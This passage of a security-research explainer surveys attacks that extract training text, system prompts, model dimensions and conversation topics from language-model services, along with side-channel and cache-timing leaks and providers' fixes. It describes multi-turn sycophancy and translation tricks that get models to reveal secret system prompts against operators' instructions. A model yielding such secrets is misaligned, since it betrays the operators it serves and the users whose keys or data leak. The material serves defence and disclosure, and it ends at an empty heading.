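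They also ran a negative control, a test that should fail if the method is sound. They tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. Such care is necessary because a model can write text that resembles a book without copying it. In its attempt at *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and similar events, but nothing long enough to count as copying, so it scored zero.

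The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best run, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1's low score is partly due to a refusal at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. A model that refuses may therefore still have the text in its weights.

The results don't show that most books are at risk. Ahmed and colleagues tested thirteen books besides the control, mostly chosen because an earlier study had found that another model had memorised much of their text. They extracted four almost completely from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright in the US. Most of the other runs recovered 10% or less of the book, and for one book the extraction failed at the first step on all four models. Famous novels also exist online in many copies,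 and the 2023 experiments found that text repeated often in the training data is easier to extract. A private letter that appeared there only once would be much harder to extract, but these experiments can't measure how much harder, because nobody outside the companies knows which private letters to look for.

The researchers notified the providers in September 2025. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product. All the companies have since released newer models, and a result for one version does not carry over to the next. But these experiments came two years after the ChatGPT attack, against models whose developers already knew about the problem, and extraction worked on two of the four models without a jailbreak.

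### Hidden instructions

Extracting a system prompt is in one way easier than extracting training data, because the model has the whole prompt in its context for every reply but memorises only a small part of its training text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a reconstruction as a leak if it reproduces the protected instructions verbatim, nearly verbatim or as a paraphrase with the same meaning.

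With that last category, it is hard to tell a leak from an invention. Almost any model asked for a travel assistant's instructions could produce something about being friendly and recommending hotels. The guess might be close to the real prompt and still reveal nothing, because the model would have written the same thing whatever the prompt contained. Researchers handle this differently depending on whether they know the real prompt.

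#### When the researchers know the prompt

In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) wrote their own prompts for a question-answering assistant. They tested it with ten models, plus an eleventh for one of their defences. Each prompt contained instructions and two documents about news, finance, law or medicine. The simulated attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request for the hidden text. In the next message, the attacker complained that the model had forgotten part of its task and asked again.

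The attack's first message succeeded 17.7% of the time on average, and the second, which added a complaint and repeated the request, succeeded 86.2% of the time. Against GPT-4, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. The attack exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who objects. In a smaller comparison, repeating the request without the complaint worked 47% of the time, and the complaint alone worked 21%. An assistant that passes a single-message test may therefore fail in an ordinary conversation.

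To score a reply, Agarwal and colleagues measured what share of the real prompt's words appeared in it in the right order, and counted 90% or more as a leak. They scored the instructions and the documents separately. When they checked the method against human judgements of 200 replies, it caught every real leak, but only 64% of the replies it flagged in the first round were leaks, against 96% in the second. These false alarms inflate the count, although the researchers concluded that the method undercounts leaks. If the sample was typical, the true average leak rates were nearer 11% in the first round and 83% in the second, which is still a very large increase.

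The models in that study date from early 2024 or before and are now obsolete. Newer models have had more training to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well this works across 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. They put a random 16-character code into each system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent guided by a human researcher then tried to get each model to reveal the code through conversation.

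A random code in the prompt helps distinguish a real leak from text the model invented. There are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, possible 16-character codes of letters and digits, so a model that prints the right one has copied it from the prompt. The software also hid the code from the attacking agent, so the agent could not accidentally give it to the model.

The attackers obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models and discarded another 17. The remaining 50 were still on the waiting list at the end. They had not leaked the code, but a longer or cleverer attack might have succeeded. More than half of the successful attacks involved a language other than English, usually French, although the secrecy instruction was in English and explicitly forbade translation.

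One success per model shows only that the model followed a user's request over the operator's order at least once, not how often it would do so again. The survey also gives an obscure role-playing model the same weight as a leading commercial one, so "eight in ten" is not the share of products or conversations at risk. Serpa and colleagues point out that a meaningless code may not stand in well for a password or a medical record, which a model might identify as sensitive and be less likely to reveal.

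A short code is also much less text to extract than a full set of instructions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) compares brief prompts that only give the model a role with commercial prompts about forty times as long. Attacks recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and even less when users could see only part of the output.

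#### When the prompt belongs to somebody else

For real products, researchers usually have nothing to compare the reply with. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the leak was real. Otherwise they sent the same request ten times and accepted a leak only if at least seven replies agreed in substance and two researchers independently judged it real.

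By these standards 1,064 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. Consistency is good evidence that the model did not invent its answers at random, since a model that makes up a long set of rules will rarely make up the same ones seven times. It is weaker evidence when the prompt is easy to guess from the application's name and public description. Sending the same request to a copy of the application with a different prompt would be a better check, but only the developer could do that.

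About 52% of the leaking applications had prompts that included instructions not to reveal the prompt, so these instructions were not enough to prevent leaks. The researchers could not tell whether the instructions helped at all, because they could not read the prompts that stayed secret to count how many had the same instructions.

Most of the extracted text was the applications' own logic, which a competitor could copy. Private documents also appeared in 4.7% of the leaking applications, and personal details of the developer, sometimes including a home address, appeared in 2.9%. In 1.6%, or about 17 applications, the prompt contained access details such as keys for outside services, private service addresses or system identifiers. One popular travel planner's prompt included its key for a commercial map service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's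 expense.

All six platforms acknowledged the findings, and Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI states in its published policy that problems with a model's behaviour fit poorly into a bug bounty programme because they are not separate defects that an engineer can fix directly.

The travel planner shows why the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose security guidance is widely used, tells developers to keep secrets such as keys, database passwords and connection details out of system prompts. Serpa and colleagues cite its warning that developers should neither treat a system prompt as secret nor rely on it to enforce security. The travel planner doesn't need its key in the prompt. The model only has to output a request for a route, and ordinary software can then add the key and call the map service without exposing the key to the model.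 Similarly, if software checks whether a user may open a file, a user who reads the rule in the prompt gains very little.

This advice can't protect the instructions themselves, which have to be in the prompt to have any effect. A business whose product is mainly a clever prompt will therefore find it hard to keep that product secret. *Just Ask* (2026), another study of prompt extraction, goes further and claims that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". Such experiments can't prove a claim that broad, because each success involves a particular model and attacker. But the results so far are reason enough for an operator deciding where to put a password to assume that the prompt will leak.

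### A leak that providers could remove

In 2024 two research groups showed that customers could learn facts about a language model from numbers returned with its replies. To choose each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs returned the highest of these probabilities, and some also let customers raise or lower the score of any token. A customer could combine the two features over many requests to work out the scores for the whole vocabulary.

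Those scores have a tell-tale structure. The last layer of the model computes them as

z = Wh

where h is a list of d numbers summarising the text so far, W is a table of weights, and z is the list of scores, one for each of v tokens. In large models v may be around 100,000 and d only a few thousand. Every possible z is therefore a combination of the d columns of W. Someone who collects more than d lists of scores will find that only d of them are independent and that the rest can be computed from those. Counting the independent lists reveals d, the width of the model, which providers often keep secret.

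In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this structure on models from OpenAI. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity about the coordinates, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, working separately, estimated that width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Neither group obtained any training text or the rest of the weights, which make up most of a model.

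There was little doubt that these extractions were real. The structure follows from how the model computes its scores, and Carlini and colleagues could check their answers both against models with published weights and with OpenAI.

This leak was also simpler to fix than the leak of memorised text. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting customers' adjustments affect the probabilities it returned, so customers could no longer use those adjustments to uncover the remaining scores. Most users of chat assistants had never needed these probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues note that customers of commercial models now typically have no access to token probabilities.

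A customer could still estimate a probability by sending the same request many times and counting the answers, but this is slow. Measuring a probability p with a standard error of s takes about p(1 − p)/s² requests. For a token that appears half the time, a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 250,000 requests, and the attack needs accurate values for thousands of lists of scores. Removing the numbers means that this kind of theft now takes far more requests. A provider can't protect memorised passages or system prompts this way, because they leak through the words of the reply, which are what the customer is paying for.

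## Measurements of what encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network cannot read the words of a reply, because chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. But with the ciphers most services now use, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant:

encrypted size = original size + C

Anyone on the path between the user and the service can also record when each message passes. They learn one size and one delay if the service sends its whole reply at once, but a size and a time for every token if it streams the reply token by token.

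Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) describes how an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token in a reply from the sizes of the encrypted packets. In its example, a model had begun an answer about Portugal. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried "Port", and the next was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". Subtracting the 91 bytes of overhead from each gives token lengths of four and two. Some services send the entire reply so far with each new token, but an eavesdropper can still find the new token's length by subtracting the size of the previous message.

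### From token lengths to sentences

A very large number of texts can fit the same lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman has two things, the first named by a four-letter noun and the second by a five-letter noun. English has enough such nouns for nearly 800,000 versions of the sentence. The researchers narrowed the possibilities by using the predictability of chatbots' writing, especially at the start of a reply.

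The researchers first split each sequence of token lengths into rough sentences, since a token one character long is almost always punctuation. They then trained two copies of T5, a language model often used for translation, to turn the lengths into English. One copy handled the opening sentence, and the other handled each later sentence, using the guess for the previous sentence as context. Most of the training text came from about 570,000 GPT-4 replies in a public dataset, and they tested on 10,000 others.

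According to the paper's summary, the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and found the topic of 53%, but these figures cover only the opening sentence of each response. A preprint by Weiss and colleagues gave 29% and 55%. Over whole responses, the attack was accurate in about 9% of cases and found the topic in 38%.

"Found the topic" also overstates some of the successes. The researchers scored each guess from −1 to 1 by how close its meaning was to the original, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. They chose that threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences gave away the subject of the real ones. In one success, the original sentence was about alcohol and liver function, but the reconstruction was about alcohol and sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about drinking and health, but would have been wrong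 about the illness. Cloudflare points out that an attacker has no true text to check a guess against, so a good reconstruction and a bad one may look equally convincing.

On live services, the attack found the topic of 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT in a browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, even though it had been trained only on GPT-4's replies. At busy times, when the services sent some tokens in groups, the rates fell to 36% and 30%. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's API, which always sent tokens in pairs. For GPT-4 replies, the rate fell from 53% to 28% when the researchers tested subjects missing from the training data. Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other replies and models.

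Weiss and colleagues told the affected companies about the leak in February 2024 and suggested that they add random padding, group tokens or send complete replies. Most had patched their systems within a month, though Anthropic, Perplexity and two smaller companies did not respond to six weeks of attempts to contact them. Cloudflare padded every message it streamed with a field of random characters, of random length. This stopped the size of a message from revealing the length of its token, but did not change when messages were sent.

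### From traffic patterns to topics

In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers published the next major attack, *Whisper Leak*. It had the simpler goal of detecting whether an encrypted conversation was about one chosen subject, and it did not require the length of each token. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and put each to a model 100 times, then added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. They repeated this for 28 commercial models, using the providers' streaming APIs, and recorded only the sizes and times of the encrypted messages.

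The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences; and a version of BERT, a language model, which took sizes and times as input in place of words. They held 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training to test the classifiers on new wordings. They also inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, because a provider's prompt cache could otherwise have changed the timing.

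They evaluated the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker flags every conversation above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of target conversations that the attacker flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives the curve. The area under it is 100% for a perfect classifier, and for one that guesses at random it is about equal to the share of target conversations in the data, which was roughly 50% here.

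The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (The paper's text gives 17 models above 98%, which does not match its table.) For Mistral Large, the score rounded to 100%. Google's Gemini models were harder to classify, with scores between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models were harder still, at 71% and 78%. Size was usually a stronger clue than timing. On Mistral Large, the best timing-only classifier scored 64%.

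The attacker's task was easier because the targets were all versions of nearly the same question, while the background questions covered rainbows, coding courses, love and many other subjects. Distinguishing questions about money laundering from questions about tax evasion or insider trading would probably be harder, but the researchers didn't test this. On the other hand, the attack used only one exchange at a time, and a long conversation would give an eavesdropper more data. When the researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, the attack kept improving as the training data grew.

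### Rare topics and false alarms

Almost half of the conversations in that experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic the proportion would be tiny, and this changes what a good AUPRC means. Suppose one conversation in 10,001 is about the target topic. If the attacker's recall is r and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of the other conversations, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

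Take a million ordinary conversations and 100 about the target topic, and suppose that the attacker catches half of the latter.

| False-alarm rate | Targets caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | Under 5% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than nineteen out of twenty people the classifier flagged would have been asking about something else. In a smaller group where one conversation in 101 is on the topic, the same false-alarm rate gives a precision of 83%. An internet provider searching a whole country's traffic therefore needs a far better classifier than someone who already suspects a particular household.

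*Whisper Leak* projects its results to a ratio of 10,000 background conversations to one target, and reports 100% precision for 17 models at 20% recall and for eight models at 50% recall. The test was too small to establish these figures. Several models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm in about 2,340 background conversations would produce, and 2,340 is a fifth of the Quora questions. "100%" therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of about that size. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no errors in n trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, or 0.13% here. At 50% recall, precision could then be just under 4%. The researchers ran five trials on different splits of the data, which adds some evidence. But even if none of the 11,716 background questions had ever caused a false alarm, the same rule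 would allow a precision as low as 16%.

The paper says these figures are extrapolations and should be read conservatively. Microsoft, in its account of the research, calls them projections limited by the volume and variety of the data. The projections are more informative where the classifier did make mistakes. For Llama 4 Scout, served by the company Groq, the classifier had an AUPRC of 97.6%, but its projected precision was 0.2% at a recall of 50% and a ratio of 10,000 to one.

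### Padding, batching and dummy packets

The *Whisper Leak* researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, for the models it hosts on Azure, in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix was a field of random text called "obfuscation". Microsoft copied it, and Mistral's fix works in much the same way. All three use essentially the padding that Cloudflare introduced in March 2024. OpenAI added it to its API almost a year and a half later, probably because the earlier repairs concentrated on the chat website.

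The researchers measured the effect of padding on a live service by collecting traffic from GPT-4o mini on Azure with and without the new field. They simulated two other defences on recorded traffic. Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together. Packet injection adds dummy messages of realistic sizes at random moments.

| Defence | Model | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
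| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Live service |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulation |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulation |

In the simulation, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models, but GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. Batching also did not protect every real service that already used it. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message. It scored 83.5% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55, and its projected precision there never rose above 0.4%. Injection cut the attack's score from sizes alone by 18 percentage points for xAI's Grok 3 mini but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It also doubled or tripled the traffic.

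Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although the attack still has an AUPRC of 92.9% on padded traffic. Microsoft may well be right about mass surveillance, where target topics are rare. In the main experiment, before any padding, the attack had a similar score of 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Azure, but with 10,000 other conversations for every target, its projected precision fell to 2.3% if the attacker tried to catch a tenth of the targets. The paper does not give the equivalent projection for padded traffic, though, and a score above 90% on balanced data would still help someone watching a few people closely.

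Random padding can't do much better than this, for two reasons. First, it hides sizes but not timing, so by the chain rule whatever the timing reveals by itself remains. Second, the noise averages out. Suppose a service adds 0 to 36 random characters to each token, with every length equally likely. The standard deviation of the padding is then about 11 characters, more than twice the length of a typical token. But the standard deviation of the total padding grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, so for a 400-token reply it is about 210 characters, against some 1,800 characters of actual text. A classifier using running totals therefore has a much clearer signal than one using single messages. Padding every message to the same length would hide the sizes completely, but the eavesdropper could still count and time the messages.

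### How faster generation adds to the leak

Timing reveals more when providers speed up their models with techniques such as speculative decoding. If a model always spent the same time on each token, its timing would reveal little. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens in advance, and several arrive together when the draft is right but only one or two when it is wrong.

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr exploited such differences in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), one of three papers collected in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. On open-source systems, they could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming help, with over 90% precision. An attacker who could also actively interfere could recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from messages on those systems. On ChatGPT and Claude,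 they could do less, distinguishing between specific messages or inferring which language the user was writing in.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, also in the Schneier on Security post, focuses on speculative decoding. The researchers used prototypes and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The eavesdropper had to work out which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random the model's choices are), the attack identified between 78% and 100% of prompts, depending on which of four speculative schemes the system used. At a temperature of 1.0, the range was 24% to 99.6%. Picking one prompt from a list of 50 is much easier than recognising a prompt the attacker has never seen. The researchers also recovered private text, at more than 25 tokens a second, from a store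 that the system used for its predictions.

A service that doesn't stream avoids these patterns, and Microsoft recommends non-streaming models to worried users, but an observer can still see how long the whole reply took. A model writes one token after another, so the total time gives a good estimate of the number of tokens. *Time Will Tell* (2024), by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie, shows how that number can reveal private information. Suppose a company uses a model to label customers' messages as positive or negative and to explain each label. If the explanations for negative messages tend to be longer, a slow reply suggests an unhappy customer. A translation of the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the delay may reveal the target language. Padding individual network messages doesn't stop either attack, because neither depends on the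 size of those messages.

### Padding that stops partway

Many people use a chat model through a business that has built its own website on a provider's API. The model's replies travel from the provider to the business, then from the business to the user. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the second leg often lacks the protections used on the first. The business's server removes the padding or grouping and streams the text to the user one token at a time, because common website frameworks work that way.

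They sorted applications into seven kinds of deployment and judged only one to be fully defended, the chat websites of large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which combined padding with batching. They attacked examples of the other six. Users asked medical or legal questions on ten topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. These are the shares of conversations whose topic the attack identified:

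| Application | Protection | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat website | None | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per message | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | About two tokens per message | 73% | 81% |
| A chat website built on GPT-4o | Batching lost on the second journey | 92% | 89% |
| A chat website run on vLLM | Padding lost on the second journey | 92% | 90% |
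| An API run on vLLM | Up to three tokens per message | 87% | 86% |

The effect is clearest for GPT-4o. An eavesdropper on the direct connection identified 73% of the medical topics correctly, and one who watched users of the website built on GPT-4o identified 92%. The researchers used their own two vLLM systems and simulated the padding on them because they found few providers that offered it. The GPT-4o and DeepSeek results come from real services.

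The same experiment isolates the effect of speculative decoding. When Zhang and colleagues ignored token lengths and used only the number of tokens in each burst, they identified 78% of the medical topics on the vLLM website and 73% on DeepSeek's site, where the model predicts several tokens at once. Even perfect padding of token lengths would leave that signal in place. On GPT-4o, they identified only 11%, no better than guessing, perhaps because OpenAI regroups its tokens before sending them.

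The paper also reconstructs whole conversations, both question and answer, by having language models propose text and checking it against the traffic. It reports recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation. The medical questions all followed a common pattern, listing symptoms and possible diseases, and the attackers had collected thousands of examples from the same application. Free conversation would presumably be harder to recover.

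Measurements from 2026 extend the attack to new settings but do not show how well the providers' fixes have worked. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. They sent every model the same 60 prompts, 100 times each, in six categories including summarising, programming and logical puzzles. A classifier trained on 48 of the prompts, using the replies alone, named the category of the other 12 correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which may be a slip.) Each test used only 12 unseen prompts, and the models were small by commercial standards.

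Their most useful result for a defender is that the classifier could largely make up for a missing clue by using the others. When they removed all information about packet sizes and retrained the classifier, it scored 59.0%. Without timing, it scored 60.1%. A provider that hides sizes and then tests only with a classifier built for sizes will therefore overestimate its protection.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded traffic from teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, from bargaining to medical reasoning. By watching one agent's traffic, they identified the task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. When they watched all the agents but removed every measure of size, they identified the task between 54% and 59% of the time from the pattern of calls and pauses alone. An agent calls its model repeatedly, so an eavesdropper can record much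 more traffic from it than from a single question.

### What an eavesdropper needs

All the passive attacks require somebody on the path between the user and the service, such as a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, an employer, an internet provider or a government. The target cannot notice the attack, because the eavesdropper only records. The eavesdropper also has to recognise the service, usually from its network address, and separate one exchange from the next. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that their attacker could do both. They also recorded traffic on the machine at the user's end, before other people's downloads could disturb it.

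The eavesdropper must then train a classifier on the same service, by sending it thousands of questions as an ordinary customer. A model update or a change in how the service groups tokens may make that work obsolete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that their staff run without permission, lists similar drawbacks for employers who use traffic analysis. The employer needs a recording point on the path and a separate trained model for each agent and provider, and the result is only probable and doesn't identify the program or person responsible. An internet provider can identify the person more easily, since it knows which subscriber is behind a connection.

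Microsoft suggests using a VPN as an additional layer of protection. A VPN hides the destination from the local network, but the VPN company and anyone beyond it can still see the traffic to the chat service. The VPN also largely preserves packet sizes and timing, so a local observer may still be able to use them.

### The cost of constant-rate traffic

The strongest defence is to send messages of equal size at equal intervals, whatever the model is doing. *Whisper Leak* describes this as strong protection that significantly increases bandwidth use and delay, but gives no figure for the increase.

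Suppose the server sends one message every 50 milliseconds, containing a token if one is ready and dummy data otherwise. Bursts and pauses in the model's output then disappear from the traffic. But a model that can write 60 tokens a second now delivers only 20, so a 300-token reply takes 15 seconds instead of five. Sending several tokens in each message would restore the speed but make messages larger for all users.

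The number of messages still reveals the length of the reply. To hide it completely, the service has to keep sending dummy messages until the total matches what the longest possible reply would need. If that maximum is 3,000 messages, a 300-token reply uses ten times the traffic it needs, and the connection stays busy for two and a half minutes, although the user can read the answer after 15 seconds.

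A compromise that adds less traffic is to round the number of messages up to the next power of two. A reply of 300 tokens then takes 512 messages, and every reply takes less than twice its real number. If replies can run to 4,096 tokens, there are only 13 possible totals, so the length reveals at most log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. An eavesdropper could still tell very short replies from very long ones, which may be enough to recognise a refusal.

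These defences do not protect the user's own message. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, an observer could identify the right category 51.7% of the time from the encrypted request alone, mainly because a request to summarise a text is much longer than a riddle. The service can't pad a message before receiving it, so the user's browser or app would have to add the padding.

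## Measurements of leaks between customers through shared caches

If a provider lets customers share a prompt cache, a customer with an ordinary account can learn about other customers' requests by timing responses, without seeing their traffic.

### Why a familiar opening is faster

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole request. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take in information from them. In a chat model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those for the first thousand tokens are the same whatever comes afterwards.

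These keys and values are the intermediate results that a prompt cache stores. Because they depend on every earlier token, the service can reuse them only up to the first difference between two requests. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, estimate the time to the first token of an uncached reply as

T ≈ a + bL

where L is the length of the request in tokens, b is the processing time per token, and a covers fixed costs such as scheduling. If the cache already holds the first c tokens, the service saves roughly bc. At a tenth of a millisecond per token, a cached opening of 2,000 tokens saves about a fifth of a second.

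A customer who sends a prompt opening for the first time and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent the same opening. The customer learns only whether text they already had in mind was sent. Who sent it could depend on whether the provider keeps a separate cache for each user, one for each organisation, or one for all its customers.

### An audit of 17 providers

Few providers said how they divided their caches, so Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, devised a statistical test to find out. The null hypothesis is that nothing one account sends affects how quickly the service answers another. Using two accounts they controlled, the researchers timed the responses to 250 requests that began like one from the other account and 250 entirely new requests. Each request was 5,000 random letters long, so it had practically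 no chance of matching a real customer's text. If the null hypothesis is true, both sets of times come from the same distribution.

They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, it takes the share of requests in each group that the service had answered by then, and finds the largest gap:

D = max [F_familiar(t) − F_new(t)]

With 250 times in each group, the probability of a gap of at least d by chance is about exp(−250d²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which means a gap of at least 27 percentage points. This threshold makes a false alarm very unlikely, but the test would usually miss a shared cache that produced a match in only one attempt out of five.

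In September and October 2024, the test detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models tested shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. A negative result did not rule out caching. The researchers found no difference in timing at DeepSeek, although its replies included the number of tokens that had come from its cache.

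A very small p-value shows that a cache is shared, but not that a single measurement is reliable. When Gu and colleagues tried to tell individual cached requests from new ones, their average precision was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5. They could not turn this signal into a practical way to recover unknown prompts, because detecting one extra matching token was too unreliable and a single mistake made every later step wrong. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt put the researchers' own text into the cache. They thought that known templates with a blank for personal details might be easier targets.

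The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model was "decoder-only", like chat models, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The cache reused the opening of an earlier text even when the ending differed, which works only if the processing of each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Giving each user a separate cache would not hide this, because a user can discover it with only their own texts.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. Some stopped sharing caches between organisations, as OpenAI did for its embedding model. Others may have only updated their documentation to warn customers about the leak.

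### The same leak behind a gateway

A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this isolation still held when customers reached a provider through a gateway, in this case OpenRouter, which Serpa and colleagues used in their survey. By default, OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests through its own account with each provider. A provider with one cache per organisation therefore treats all these customers as a single organisation, and they share a cache.

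The tests ran in November and December 2025, with one model from each of three providers. Besides measuring times, Fahey read a field in some replies that gives the number of cached tokens. These are the signs of sharing between two separate customers:

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter, default | OpenRouter, customer's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | None | Difference in timing, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | None |
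| Groq | None | Cached tokens in 100% of tests | None |
| OpenAI | None | Cached tokens in 4.8% of tests | None |

In 2024, Fireworks shared its cache among all customers. By late 2025, the test no longer detected sharing among customers with direct access, but those behind OpenRouter were sharing a cache again. Fireworks's isolation separated accounts as designed, but OpenRouter had put many customers behind one account. Traffic padding failed in a similar way when businesses' own servers removed it before passing replies to users.

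The OpenAI result is the weakest, with matches in about 12 of 250 tests, or roughly 5%, well below the 50% that Fahey had set as his criterion for this kind of evidence. But random text should never match by accident, so if the reported counts are right, even 12 matches indicate a real leak, though one too rare for the timing test to have detected.

At Groq, the timing evidence did not reach the threshold, but the leak showed up in the service's reported count of cached tokens. Hiding the time difference would therefore not have been enough to prevent the leak. Many providers also charge less for cached tokens, so a customer might be able to work out the count from the bill.

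Fahey's experiments tested only for matches with known text. Fahey warns that attackers could reconstruct whole prompts and cites the 2024 audit as showing that this is feasible, but the audit reported that its attempts failed.

He first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access. He recommends that gateways pass on a separate identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each identifier. OpenAI already accepts a cache key with each request, but the key only influences which server handles the request, so two customers can still share a cache.

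Like a gateway, a business that serves all its users through one provider account puts them in one cache. Its software adds the system prompt to every request, so one user could match the start of another's request without having to guess that prompt. But if the software places each user's own details before the message, the match ends at those details.

### When the time difference is measurable

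In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) ran models on their own servers and tested when an observer could distinguish cached from uncached requests, by measuring how much the distributions of their response times overlapped. Longer shared prompt openings and larger models made the two easier to tell apart. The difference was negligible with a model of half a billion parameters, but clear with models of 7 to 70 billion once the shared opening was long enough. A faster chip narrowed the gap by speeding up uncached requests.

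These three effects follow from the saving of bc, because a longer opening increases c, a larger model increases b, and faster hardware reduces b. Load instead acted through queueing delays, which increasingly obscured the saving as more requests arrived each second, until the two distributions nearly coincided. A busy server still offers little dependable protection, because an attacker may be able to wait for a quiet hour.

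The evidence on model size is mixed. Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship across models on Fireworks, possibly because the company ran larger models on more or faster chips. Yan and Zhang controlled the hardware and tried to use timing to identify a hidden word from 467 candidates. They succeeded 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33% on one with 8 billion and 6% on one with 1.8 billion. Results on request length are more consistent. In the 2024 audit, accuracy was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as requests became very short.

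### What the 52.5% figure measures

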